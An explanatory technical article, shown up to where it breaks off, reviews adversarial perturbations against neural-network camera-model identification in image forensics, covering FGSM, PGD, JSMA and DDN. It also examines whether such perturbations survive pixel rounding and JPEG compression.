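# Adversarial perturbations against camera-model identification, and whether they survive compression

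## How a photograph reveals which camera took it

Camera-model identification uses traces in an image's pixels to infer the make and model of the camera that took it. Device identification is narrower. It identifies the individual camera, so it must distinguish one iPhone 6 from another. Both belong to image forensics, the study of where digital images come from and whether anyone has altered them. Investigators use them to trace the owners of illegal pictures, and they are also relevant to copyright disputes. An image file's metadata normally records which camera took it, but Kuzin, Fattakhov and colleagues (2018), in *Camera Model Identification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, call metadata very unreliable because people can easily edit it and it may be lost when software saves the image again.

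Pixels can also be edited, though this is harder than editing a text field. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Güera, Bestagini and colleagues (2018), in *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification*, used such perturbations to make a neural network attribute images to the wrong camera model. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may need to fool a classifier they have never seen, which is a different task from fooling one they hold. A perturbation that fools either kind of classifier may still fail once a website has recompressed the image.

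### Traces along the imaging pipeline

Camera lenses slightly curve straight lines near the edge of the frame (radial distortion) and darken the corners (vignetting). These effects change gradually across the picture and depend mainly on the optical design, so they help identify the camera model. Zooming or changing the lens alters them, which makes them weaker evidence.

A colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters, sits over the sensor behind the lens. Cameras need it because a sensor can typically measure only one primary colour at each pixel, according to *2018 IEEE Signal Processing Cup*, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's brief for a student competition on camera-model identification. The filters usually repeat in a pattern of two by two pixels, often one red, two green and one blue.

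The sensor then turns light into numbers. Small flaws in its silicon make some pixels a little more sensitive than their neighbours. The resulting pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), stays the same from picture to picture and differs between two cameras of the same model. Investigators can estimate the pattern from a set of a camera's images, then test for it in a new image to judge whether the same camera took it.

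At this point each pixel holds one colour value out of three. The next step, demosaicing, fills in the other two by interpolating from nearby pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are calculated rather than measured. Manufacturers write their own interpolation algorithms. If a camera fills in each missing green value with the plain average of its four green neighbours, that relation holds throughout the image. Giving more weight to neighbours along an edge produces a different relation. These statistical dependencies are among the main traces a camera model leaves.

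The camera then applies white balance, colour correction and gamma correction (a curve that redistributes brightness), with settings that vary between models. Finally, it compresses the image as a JPEG, rounding the image's frequency components in steps listed in a quantisation table. Manufacturers use proprietary tables, so the rounding also carries information about the model.

The traces left by a camera model and by an individual device partly overlap. Andrews, Zhang and Griffin (2020), in *Conditional Adversarial Camera Model Anonymization*, point out that the sensor's pattern is specific to one device only before demosaicing (colour interpolation). Demosaicing and compression then mix characteristics of the model into it. Conversely, a classifier trained to recognise a model from a single camera may have learned that camera's sensor pattern instead.

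Neural networks are much better at identifying a camera's model than at identifying the individual device. Li and Law (2025), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Source Camera Identification and Device Linking*, reviewed 30 studies and found an average accuracy of 0.92 for models. For devices, the average was about 0.82 when the test set had fewer than two devices per model, and 0.44 when it had more. The 0.82 figure probably overstates how well the networks distinguish devices, since identifying the model also identifies the device when the set has only one camera of each model. Methods based on PRNU reached 0.90 or more on 19 devices when they used fifty smooth images to estimate each camera's pattern.

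Li and Law also ran a small test in which processing affected the two kinds of trace very differently. The average PRNU match score fell from 63.37 to 0.15 when they took photographs with a phone's built-in vividness setting, and to 0.27 with a beautifying app. Both scores are far below any usable threshold. A network trained to recognise camera models still identified the model correctly for 13 of 15 images in each case, compared with 14 of 15 without the enhancement. Fifteen images is a small sample, but the drop in the PRNU score is too large to be due to chance.

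### The main image collections

Most experiments on attacks and defences draw on the same few sets of photographs.

- **The Dresden Image Database** (2010) holds nearly 17,000 images from 73 cameras of about 25 models. Every camera photographed the same 83 scenes. *The Forchheim Image Database* (2020) explains the value of that design: researchers can keep the scenes used for testing out of training, so that a classifier cannot score well by recognising the place. The set contains only compact and single-lens reflex cameras, with no smartphones and no copies from social networks.
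- **VISION** (2017) covers 35 phones and tablets of 11 brands. It has 11,732 original images. Its makers passed 7,565 of these through Facebook at two quality settings and through WhatsApp, which brings the total to 34,427 images, and they added 1,914 videos. The paired originals and copies make it useful for studying recompression.
- **The 2018 IEEE challenge set** comes from the IEEE Signal Processing Society's competition. Iglovikov (2018), in *Forensic Deep Learning*, a participant's account, gives 2,750 training images, 275 from each of ten cameras: nine phones, among them the iPhone 4s, iPhone 6 and Samsung Galaxy S4, and one Sony NEX-7.

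The challenge organisers took the test images with a second device of each model, so that a match on PRNU could not help. To limit clues from lens distortion, they released only the central 512 by 512 pixels of each test image, where the distortion is weakest. They also altered half of the test images in one of three ways: JPEG compression at quality 70 or 90, resizing by a factor between 0.5 and 2, or gamma correction.

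### How a classifier learns the traces

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image through layers of small filters, and training adjusts the filters' weights until the output matches the known answers. In *First Steps Toward Camera Model Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bondi, Baroffio and colleagues (2016) built one of the first CNNs for identifying camera models, and many later networks follow its general design.

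Bondi and colleagues cut up to 32 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each photograph, excluding patches with saturated pixels and preferring those of medium brightness. They gave each patch its photograph's label. The network reduced each patch to 128 numbers, which its last layer converted during training into a probability for each camera model. For the final decision, they replaced that layer with a set of simple linear classifiers, one for each pair of models, which together labeled each patch. The photograph then received the label that most of its patches had. Güera and colleagues used patches of 32 by 32 pixels, had the network label each patch directly, and also took a majority vote.

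Small patches multiply the training data, allow many votes on one photograph, and show too little of the scene for the network to rely on it. Bondi and colleagues tested 18 camera models from the Dresden dataset, using scenes and devices kept out of training, and identified the correct model for more than 93% of single patches. The errors clustered in two Sony cameras, the DSC-H50 and the DSC-W170, at 63.5% and 56.0%. A preliminary analysis indicated that the same technique could not directly identify individual cameras.

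Many designs go further and suppress the scene before classification begins. A high-pass filter does this by removing slow changes in brightness and keeping fine detail. Another method subtracts a smoothed copy of the image and keeps the noise residual. A constrained first layer learns its own filters under a fixed rule: the weight on the central pixel is −1 and the weights on the surrounding pixels sum to 1. If x₀ is the central pixel and x₁, x₂ and so on are its neighbours, the output is

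r = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) − x₀, with w₁ + w₂ + … = 1.

The term in brackets predicts the central pixel from the surrounding pixels, and r is the error of that prediction. In a patch of sky where every pixel has the same value, r is zero. Most of the scene is similarly predictable, so little of it appears in r, which still contains edges, noise and the small regularities left by demosaicing.

In *RemNet*, Rafi, Tonmoy and colleagues (2019) measured how much suppression helps. Their network learns what to subtract from the image instead of using a fixed filter or a fixed rule for the weights. It cuts each of 20 larger regions of a photograph into patches, averages the patch probabilities within each region, and takes a vote across the regions. On 540 Dresden test images from unseen devices, it reached 97.03% accuracy. A network with a constrained first layer reached 95.56%, and Bondi and colleagues'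 network, which has no suppression stage, reached 90.55%. Adding the learned subtraction in front of Bondi and colleagues' network raised its accuracy to 95.92%. The gap between 97.03% and 95.56% is only eight photographs, so the ranking of the better designs means little. The gain from adding suppression is more convincing, because it appeared in all four networks they tested with and without it.

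Suppression is still not required. Without it, Kuzin and colleagues came second of 582 teams in the 2018 challenge, with 98% accuracy. They took an existing deep network trained to recognise objects and retrained it on 78,807 photographs, most of them collected from the web. Their network needed surprisingly large inputs. Iglovikov reports that crops had to measure at least 250 by 250 pixels for accuracy above 90%, and suggests that in-camera processing links pixels over long distances. Part of the effect may come from the training, which used crops of 480 by 480. Andrews and colleagues similarly point out that lens effects vary slowly across the image, so a high-pass filter removes them.

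Different networks thus reach similar answers from partly different evidence, but some are more accurate than others. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2019) trained four classifiers on the ten challenge cameras and tested them on unattacked patches of 256 by 256 pixels. Two general-purpose deep networks, Xception and InceptionV3, scored 97.0% and 95.4%. Two early forensic designs, by Bondi and colleagues and by Tuama and colleagues, scored 87.1% and 74.1%. More recent work still focuses on relations between pixels. In *PDC-ViT*, Elharrouss, Akbari and colleagues (2025) compute differences between neighbouring pixels and pass them to a vision transformer, a network that weighs all parts of its input against one another. They report 94.30% on VISION.

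This makes camera identification different from object recognition, where most research on adversarial perturbations began. A network that recognises dogs relies on shapes and contrasts that anyone can see, so a perturbation has to overturn strong evidence with a weak change. In camera identification, the evidence is tiny variations between pixels, and the subject of the photograph interferes with detecting them. These variations are about as faint as the perturbation and often lie in the same fine detail.

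Camera-model identification relies on tiny variations in the image, which are easy to mask. Any process that smooths or rounds away fine detail can also remove the perturbation along with the camera trace. A perturbation that disrupts the details one network uses may not affect those another network uses. Cozzolino and colleagues link the reliance on tiny variations to a known difficulty in forensics, which is that attacks computed on one classifier often fail on another.

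### What attackers want and what they know

Some attackers want to hide a picture's source. Andrews and colleagues say that human rights activists, photojournalists and whistle-blowers have good reason to prevent anyone from linking a picture to their camera. An untargeted attack, which makes the classifier output any wrong camera, is enough for them.

Making a photograph appear to come from another camera requires a targeted attack, which causes the classifier to output a camera the attacker has chosen. The idea of framing a camera is older than neural-network classifiers. Güera and colleagues describe how someone with access to a camera's images can estimate its fingerprint and add it to an unrelated picture.

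Passing a synthetic image off as a photograph is also a targeted task. A synthetic image has never been through a lens or a sensor, so it lacks camera traces, and forensic analysts treat their absence as a sign of fabrication. Cozzolino and colleagues therefore add the traces of a real camera model to synthetic faces and other generated images. Researchers also carry out attacks of every kind to find out how far a court should trust the attribution.

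Untargeted and targeted attacks have different criteria for success, so their success rates have different baselines without any perturbation. Let F(x) be the classifier's list of camera probabilities for image x, y the true camera and x′ the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds when the highest probability in F(x′) belongs to any camera other than y, and a targeted attack succeeds only when it belongs to the camera the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. With no perturbation, the untargeted success rate equals the classifier's error rate, which on the figures above is 3% for Xception and about 26% for Tuama and colleagues' network. For targeted attacks on synthetic images with ten cameras, Cozzolino and colleagues give an average of 10% without any attack.

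Attackers also differ in what they know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, they have its architecture and all its weights, so they can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they have less. Some can submit images and see the outputs, which they may use to train a substitute. Others cannot interact with the classifier at all. Andrews and colleagues study this last case, assuming only that the attacker can obtain photographs similar to those in the classifier's training set. Cozzolino and colleagues assume even less. Their attacker has images from the target camera but does not know which other cameras the classifier can identify.

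An attacker without access to the analyst's classifier may compute the perturbation on their own classifier and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the analyst's. Cozzolino and colleagues consider this the realistic case, since an analyst can choose any classifier and has no reason to tell the attacker which.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attack that ruins the picture is of little use, so experiments report how much the image changed. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB). To compute it, take the difference between the original and the altered image at every pixel and colour channel, square the differences and average them. The square root of that average is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, in grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Then

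PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS), and conversely RMS = 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and every 6 dB halves the RMS change.

| PSNR | RMS change in grey levels | Share of the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 31 dB | 7.2 | 2.8% |
| 35 dB | 4.5 | 1.8% |
| 45 dB | 1.4 | 0.6% |

Changing every pixel value by one grey level gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB. Cozzolino and colleagues set the attacks they compared to about 31 dB, a much larger change, so that none could perform better simply by altering the image more.

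PSNR is based on an average over the whole image, so it cannot show whether a person would notice the change. Noise of seven grey levels can be invisible in grass but obvious in a clear sky. Güera and colleagues chose flat, bright images for their experiments because such images are harder to modify without visible distortion. PSNR also does not depend on whether a change lies in coarse or fine detail. JPEG compression treats the two differently, so it can affect two perturbations with the same PSNR very differently.

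## Computing a perturbation from the classifier's gradient

Training a neural network and attacking it rely on the same calculation. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is. For a camera classifier, the usual loss is J(x, y) = −log F_y(x), where F_y(x) is the probability that the network assigns to the true camera y. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

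A gradient attack keeps the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which has one number for each colour value of each pixel. If the number is positive, raising that value slightly would increase the loss, and if it is negative, lowering the value slightly would. The attacker changes the values in the direction that increases the loss.

### The fast gradient sign method

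Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1 or −1, and ε is the step size. The attacker runs the image through the network once, runs backpropagation once, then adds ε to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every one with a negative gradient. The gradient's magnitude can be ignored because, if the only limit is that no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to change every value by the full amount.

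This version is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen camera t instead:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

A linear score shows why such small steps can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two cameras according to the total. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the step be 0.005, which is 1.3 grey levels out of 255. Moving one input shifts the score by only 0.00005. FGSM moves each input in the direction of its weight's sign, so all the shifts add up:

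change in score = 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.15.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Its typical effect is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.003, which is 55 times smaller than the 0.15 change from the FGSM step. Whether 0.15 is enough to change the classifier's answer depends on the gap between the two cameras' scores. If the weights sum to zero, as in a high-pass filter, a flat grey patch contributes nothing to the score. A camera trace 0.005 in size that matched the weights perfectly would contribute 0.15, and a single FGSM step in the opposite direction would cancel it.

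In general the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. It grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. A step of 0.25, which is large but left the digits readable, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

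They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. If this argument held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in one region where the network acts as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against the explanation more than against the method, because the loss can keep rising while the slope changes. However, the gradient at the original image becomes a poorer guide as the step grows.

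### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the changing slope by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))).

Here xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the size of one step. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With ε = 0.005 and α = 0.002, a value of 0.500 that rises three times goes to 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506, and the projection reduces it to 0.505. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the value can reverse direction, which cannot happen in FGSM's single step. For a targeted attack, the attacker again uses the loss for t and subtracts the step.

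PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from random points within the allowed range. On two collections of pictures, one of digits and one of small objects, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five images from each collection, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no other attack that relies only on gradients will do much better.

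PGD's multiple steps can be only modestly more effective than FGSM's single step. *CAM-VFD* (2026) reports both attacks on a forged-video detector with 99.74% accuracy on clean inputs. With perturbations limited to 8/255 on all the detector's inputs, FGSM reduced accuracy to 82.31% and twenty steps of PGD reduced it to 77.68%. On other forensic networks, FGSM is already so effective that PGD cannot improve on it. In *CAMME* (2025), either attack reduced the F1 score (which accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms) of DE-FAKE, a synthetic-image detector, from 98.86 to zero.

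Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), a related method, searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier instead of fixing its size in advance. Andrews and colleagues ran it on their own camera classifier. At each step, DDN follows the gradient itself, scaled to a standard length, rather than only its signs. It then shrinks the allowed distance from the original if the image already fools the network and enlarges it if not. The resulting images had a mean PSNR of 69.3 dB, which corresponds to an RMS change of less than a tenth of a grey level.

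### Changing a few pixels a lot

FGSM and PGD spread a small change over the whole image, whereas the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, each by a large amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed JSMA for targeted attacks (*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, 2015).

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, with one entry ∂F_j/∂x_i for every class j and every input i. From it the attacker gives each input a score for the target class t:

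S(x, t)[i] = (∂F_t/∂x_i) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|.

The score is zero if raising the input would lower the target's output, or would raise the total output of the other classes. A high score therefore marks an input that helps the target and hurts its rivals. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the best combined score.
3. Change both by a fixed amount.
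4. Stop if the network names the target or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. Otherwise start again.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, while another has derivatives of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their derivatives sum to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair does.

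They also took the derivatives from the layer before the final probabilities. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the target's probability always lowers the combined probability of the other classes, which would make the second condition redundant. Converting to probabilities also produces extreme derivatives.

On handwritten digits, the attack reached its target in 97.1% of cases, and the successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Each change added 1 to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which sets any pixel to its maximum. If 4% of the pixels cross the full scale, the PSNR is about 14 dB. A black-and-white digit is still readable with a few extra white dots, but the same dots would stand out in a photograph of a clear sky.

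### The first demonstration on a camera classifier

Güera and colleagues presented an attack on camera-model identification at a computer-vision workshop in 2017. They used FGSM for untargeted attacks and JSMA for targeted ones. Barni, Stamm and Tondi describe it as a first attack of this type on such classifiers in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*.

The data came from a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It contained 1,611 images from ten camera models, ranging from phones to single-lens reflex cameras. Nearly all showed flat, bright scenes such as a cloudy sky or a white screen. Güera and colleagues cut 500 random patches of 32 by 32 pixels from each image, 805,500 in total. They used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept all the patches from one photograph in the same group.

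Their classifier was a 40-layer DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. After five passes through the training data, it identified the camera for 97.7% of single test patches. They attacked only the patches it had classified correctly, so the error rate before the attack was zero.

The FGSM experiments used ten step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01. The paper does not state its pixel scale, so the grey levels and PSNR below assume values from 0 to 1. The changes would be even smaller on other common scales.

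| Step ε | Error rate | Average confidence | Change per value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.4% | 97.7% | 0.26 grey levels | 60 dB |
| 0.005 | 93.1% | 95.3% | 1.3 grey levels | 46 dB |
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 92.3% | 2.6 grey levels | 40 dB |

Güera and colleagues considered 0.005 the best compromise between errors and visible change. In one example, the network gave a 97.9% probability that a patch came from a camera labelled AS-One before the attack, and a 99.4% probability that it came from another, PAR-1476, afterwards.

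A step ten times larger added less than five percentage points to the error rate. The network had already failed at the smallest step tested, so the experiment does not show the smallest perturbation that would work. An error rate of 91.4% is close to the 90% that uniform guessing among ten cameras would produce. Unlike a random guesser, however, the attacked network has high confidence in its wrong answers, so an analyst gets no warning.

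By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues needed a step of 0.25 to reach an error rate of 89.4% with a deep network on handwritten digits. The networks and images differ too much to compare the step sizes exactly, but the gap is consistent with the idea that camera classifiers depend on much fainter evidence. Güera and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from following the gradient and how much would have come from any disturbance to such a sensitive network.

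JSMA's success rates ranged from 99.2% to 99.7% across the ten target cameras, with average confidence of about 88%. The paper labels these rates "error rate" but describes the patches as misclassified as the chosen camera, so they amount to targeted success rates.

JSMA's success rates are higher than FGSM's, even though a targeted attack is harder. JSMA had an advantage because it repeats its step until it succeeds and can drive pixels to their minimum or maximum. Güera and colleagues acknowledge that people can usually spot the changes it makes. In their example, the classifier attributed a patch from one camera (ES-D5100) to another (PAR-1233) with 89.6% confidence, but the patch had obvious marks in its upper corners. Their conclusion that the altered images look unchanged therefore applies only to FGSM. They do not report the PSNR for either attack or the number of pixels that JSMA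 changed.

### From patches to photographs

All these results are for single patches, whereas an analyst would label a whole photograph by a majority vote of its patches. JSMA succeeded on over 99% of patches, so the vote would very probably go to the target camera. For FGSM, the outcome depends on how the 6.9% of patches on which it failed at a step of 0.005 were distributed. If they were spread evenly over all photographs, the true camera would rarely win the vote, but if most came from a few photographs, those could keep their correct label. The test patches came from only 157 photographs, so a few unusual ones could affect the result.

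The attack also perturbed each patch separately after the analyst's software had cut it out, an advantage that an outsider would lack. Someone disguising a photograph must alter the whole picture before handing it over, without knowing where the software will randomly cut it. Güera and colleagues did not test whether a perturbation computed for one patch still works when the analyst's patch starts a few pixels away.

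The choice of flat images also makes the results harder to interpret. Images from two of the cameras showed a cloudy sky, and images from two others showed a white screen. A network could partly tell these cameras apart by the colour or brightness of the scene, so the attack may have disrupted scene recognition as well as the detection of camera traces. The paper also does not describe using different devices for training and testing, so the network may have learned the pattern of a particular sensor.

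Finally, Güera and colleagues perturbed patches stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers and fed them directly to the network, without saving them as image files. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, and rounding to those can erase a change of 0.26. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists clipping to the valid range as an option in CleverHans, the software library they used, but Güera and colleagues do not mention using it. Without clipping, some perturbed values might exceed the maximum pixel value, especially in bright images, where many values may already be close to it. Güera and colleagues also did not compress the images after the attack. *On the vulnerability of deep learning to adversarial attacks* (Marra, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva, 2018) addressed this gap with JPEG images from 29 camera models.

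### Whether the attacker needs the network

Güera and colleagues' method, as they describe it, requires the network's weights, although they state that it "does not require direct access to the CNN" and needs only its predictions. For FGSM, they compute the derivative of the network's loss by backpropagation, which uses the weights. The predictions supply only the label y in that loss. For JSMA, they use the derivatives of the network's outputs.

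The works they built on do not support the claim either. Papernot and colleagues assume a white-box attacker for JSMA and treat an attacker who can only query the network as a separate, weaker case. The CleverHans function for FGSM adds its calculation to the model's computation graph, so running it requires the model. Barni and colleagues list the camera attack among perfect-knowledge attacks, and Cozzolino and colleagues call it white-box.

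An attacker who sees only the classifier's predictions can sometimes still compute a perturbation, but this requires an extra stage that Güera and colleagues did not include. If the classifier returns exact probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the output changes. For one 32 by 32 colour patch, each step takes 3,072 queries, plus one for the unchanged patch.

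Another route is to train a substitute on the classifier's answers and compute the perturbation on that. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves how good the substitute must be. Suppose its score for the target never differs from the real classifier's by more than e on any image the attacker could produce, and the attacker's search ends within a of the substitute's best score. The real classifier's score for the attacker's image is then at least

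W − 2e − a,

where W is the best score a white-box attacker could reach. The error e counts twice because the substitute may underrate the best image and overrate the one the attacker picks. With W = 0.90, e = 0.05 and a = 0.02, the guaranteed score is 0.78. The same bound holds for averages over many images.

Yao also shows that an attacker can obtain such a substitute if the classifier puts a simple final layer on top of a publicly available network and returns all its probabilities. The attacker can then recover that layer exactly by solving linear equations, which takes one query per feature that the public network produces. In experiments with detectors of AI-generated images, PGD on the recovered classifier performed almost as well as a white-box attack. Returning only a yes or no, with the option to abstain, reduced the attack's success.

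Those detectors were not camera classifiers, and an attacker cannot copy an analyst's network if it is private and answers no queries. The attacker must then compute the perturbation on a network trained on similar photographs and hope that it also fools the analyst's network. When Andrews and colleagues tried this with FGSM and six cameras, the altered images were attributed to the chosen camera about 16% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing. The error rates above 90% and targeted success above 99% in Güera and colleagues' experiments are therefore white-box results.

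## What rounding and JPEG compression do to a small perturbation

Güera and colleagues never saved their perturbed patches as image files, but anyone who wants to send someone a disguised photograph has to save it. Saving rounds every pixel value to a whole grey level, and saving as a JPEG also rounds the image's frequency components. Either kind of rounding can remove a perturbation as small as the ones in their experiment.

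### Saving whole grey levels

If the attacker works with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a step of 0.001 is 0.26 grey levels. A value of 120 becomes 120.26 or 119.74, and both round back to 120. The same happens at every pixel, so the saved image is identical to the original photograph. A step of 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels, which turns 120 into 121.3 or 118.7. These round to 121 and 119, so the perturbation keeps its pattern and loses about a fifth of its size.

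On this scale, rounding would reduce the ten step sizes that Güera and colleagues tested to three different attacks and one that does nothing:

| Step ε | Grey levels before rounding | Grey levels after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.002 to 0.005 | 0.51 to 1.28 | 1 |
| 0.006 to 0.009 | 1.53 to 2.30 | 2 |
| 0.010 | 2.55 | 3 |

The scale is an assumption, however. If the values ran from −1 to 1, another common choice, each step would be half as large in grey levels, and rounding would erase every step up to 0.003. If they ran from 0 to 255, rounding would erase all ten steps. The 91.4% error rate at the smallest step therefore cannot apply to a saved photograph on any of these scales. The 93.1% error rate at a step of 0.005 could apply, unless the values ran from 0 to 255.

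Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level. Then 120.26 still becomes 120, but 119.74 becomes 119, so half of the attack survives as changes of a full level. This is equivalent to darkening the whole image by half a level and adding a pattern of ±0.5 in the attacker's direction, which would make the attack stronger than the one the attacker computed.

Attacks such as DDN change some pixels more than others, so rounding removes some changes and enlarges others. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) calculated the net effect on a perturbation in a random direction. Rounding shrinks the perturbation overall if its RMS size is below about 0.28 grey levels (a PSNR of 59 dB) and enlarges it otherwise. At 0.28, only about 8% of the values change by more than half a level and so remain changed after rounding. The DDN images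 of Andrews and colleagues had an RMS change of 0.09. In an ordinary file, which stores whole grey levels, a change that small is possible only if fewer than 1% of the values differ from the original.

Bonnet and colleagues also tested rounding on FGSM attacks against ResNet-18, an object-recognition network, using 1,000 photographs. When the attack changed pixels by less than half a grey level, rounding restored the original photographs. Rounding increased changes just above half a level to a full level, which fooled the network on almost every image.

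A change of one grey level can be enough to fool forensic networks too. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, changed pixels only by whole grey levels because real images have to be rounded for storage. They attacked networks that detect manipulations such as blurring and resizing. Before the attack, one network with a constrained first layer detected at least 90% of the altered patches for each of eight manipulations. After a one-level FGSM attack computed on that same network, it detected at most 0.02%.

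Smaller changes also work, at least until the image is saved and its pixel values are rounded. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) fooled similar detectors with changes of about 0.26 grey levels, but they warn that rounding can erase changes this small.

An attacker who has the classifier can preserve most of the perturbation's effect by choosing which way each value rounds. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to round a value up if raising it increases the classifier's loss, and down if lowering it does. A change of +0.26 then becomes +1 instead of 0, which preserves its effect but makes the perturbation larger.

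Bonnet and colleagues try to keep the change small as well. For each pixel value, let u be the change the attack computed and q the rounding error, so that u + q is a whole number. Let g be the rate at which the classifier's preference for the true class grows with that value. Their method rounds up or down, whichever gives the smaller value of

(u + q)² + λgq.

The first term is the size of the final change, and the second estimates its effect on the classifier. A search then finds the smallest λ at which the network still misclassifies the image, in at most 18 runs of the network per image. Attacks rounded this way succeeded almost as often as the floating-point originals. In one example, plain rounding left an RMS change of 0.23 grey levels, and the network correctly labelled a street sign. Rounding with this method left a change of 0.32, and the network labelled the sign a doormat.

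*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a simpler fix, which is to round the image and then adjust individual pixel values until the attack is as strong as before. Rounding therefore mainly hinders attackers who ignore it or cannot test their images on the classifier.

### From pixels to JPEG coefficients

JPEG's rounding is coarser and applies to patterns of pixels instead of single pixels. The JPEG standard, ITU's *Digital compression and coding of continuous-tone still images* (1992), is still in force. According to *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), the encoder converts the colours, splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, transforms each block into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds them. It then compresses the rounded coefficients without further loss.

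The colour conversion replaces red, green and blue with one brightness value and two colour values:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, Cb = 0.564(B − Y), Cr = 0.713(R − Y).

Encoders also add 128 to Cb and Cr, but this constant doesn't affect how much they change. Raising red, green and blue by 1 raises Y by 1 and leaves Cb and Cr unchanged. But FGSM picks a sign for each colour separately. If it raises red and blue by 1 and lowers green by 1, Y falls by only 0.17, while Cb rises by 0.66 and Cr by 0.84. Most of that perturbation is in Cb and Cr, which JPEG stores less precisely than Y.

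By default, the encoder in a widely used JPEG library stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, as set in Debian's *jcparam.c*. In effect, it averages the colour values in each square of two by two pixels. A colour change that alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel therefore averages to zero, while one with the same sign across the square survives the averaging.

The encoder then applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. If f(x, y) is the value at column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 7, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

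F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16],

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other frequency. F(0, 0) measures the average level of the block, and F(7, 7) measures the finest alternation in both directions. The transform itself loses nothing.

It is also linear, a property that *Feature Distillation* (2018) uses to separate an image from an attack on it: each coefficient of the attacked image is the original coefficient plus the perturbation's own. The two interact only at the next stage, quantisation. There the encoder divides each coefficient by its entry Q(u, v) in the quantisation table and keeps the nearest whole number:

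D(u, v) = round[F(u, v) / Q(u, v)].

The decoder multiplies D by Q, so every restored coefficient is a whole multiple of its step Q. It then reverses the transform and the colour conversion, and rounds the pixel values to integers.

### One block at different quality settings

The standard brightness table has a step of 16 for the lowest-frequency coefficient and 99 for the highest-frequency one. At a JPEG quality q of 50 or more, the library in Debian scales every entry to (200 − 2q) percent and rounds to a whole number. These two steps therefore become 8 and 50 at quality 75, and 2 and 10 at quality 95. The procedure is the same with a manufacturer's own table.

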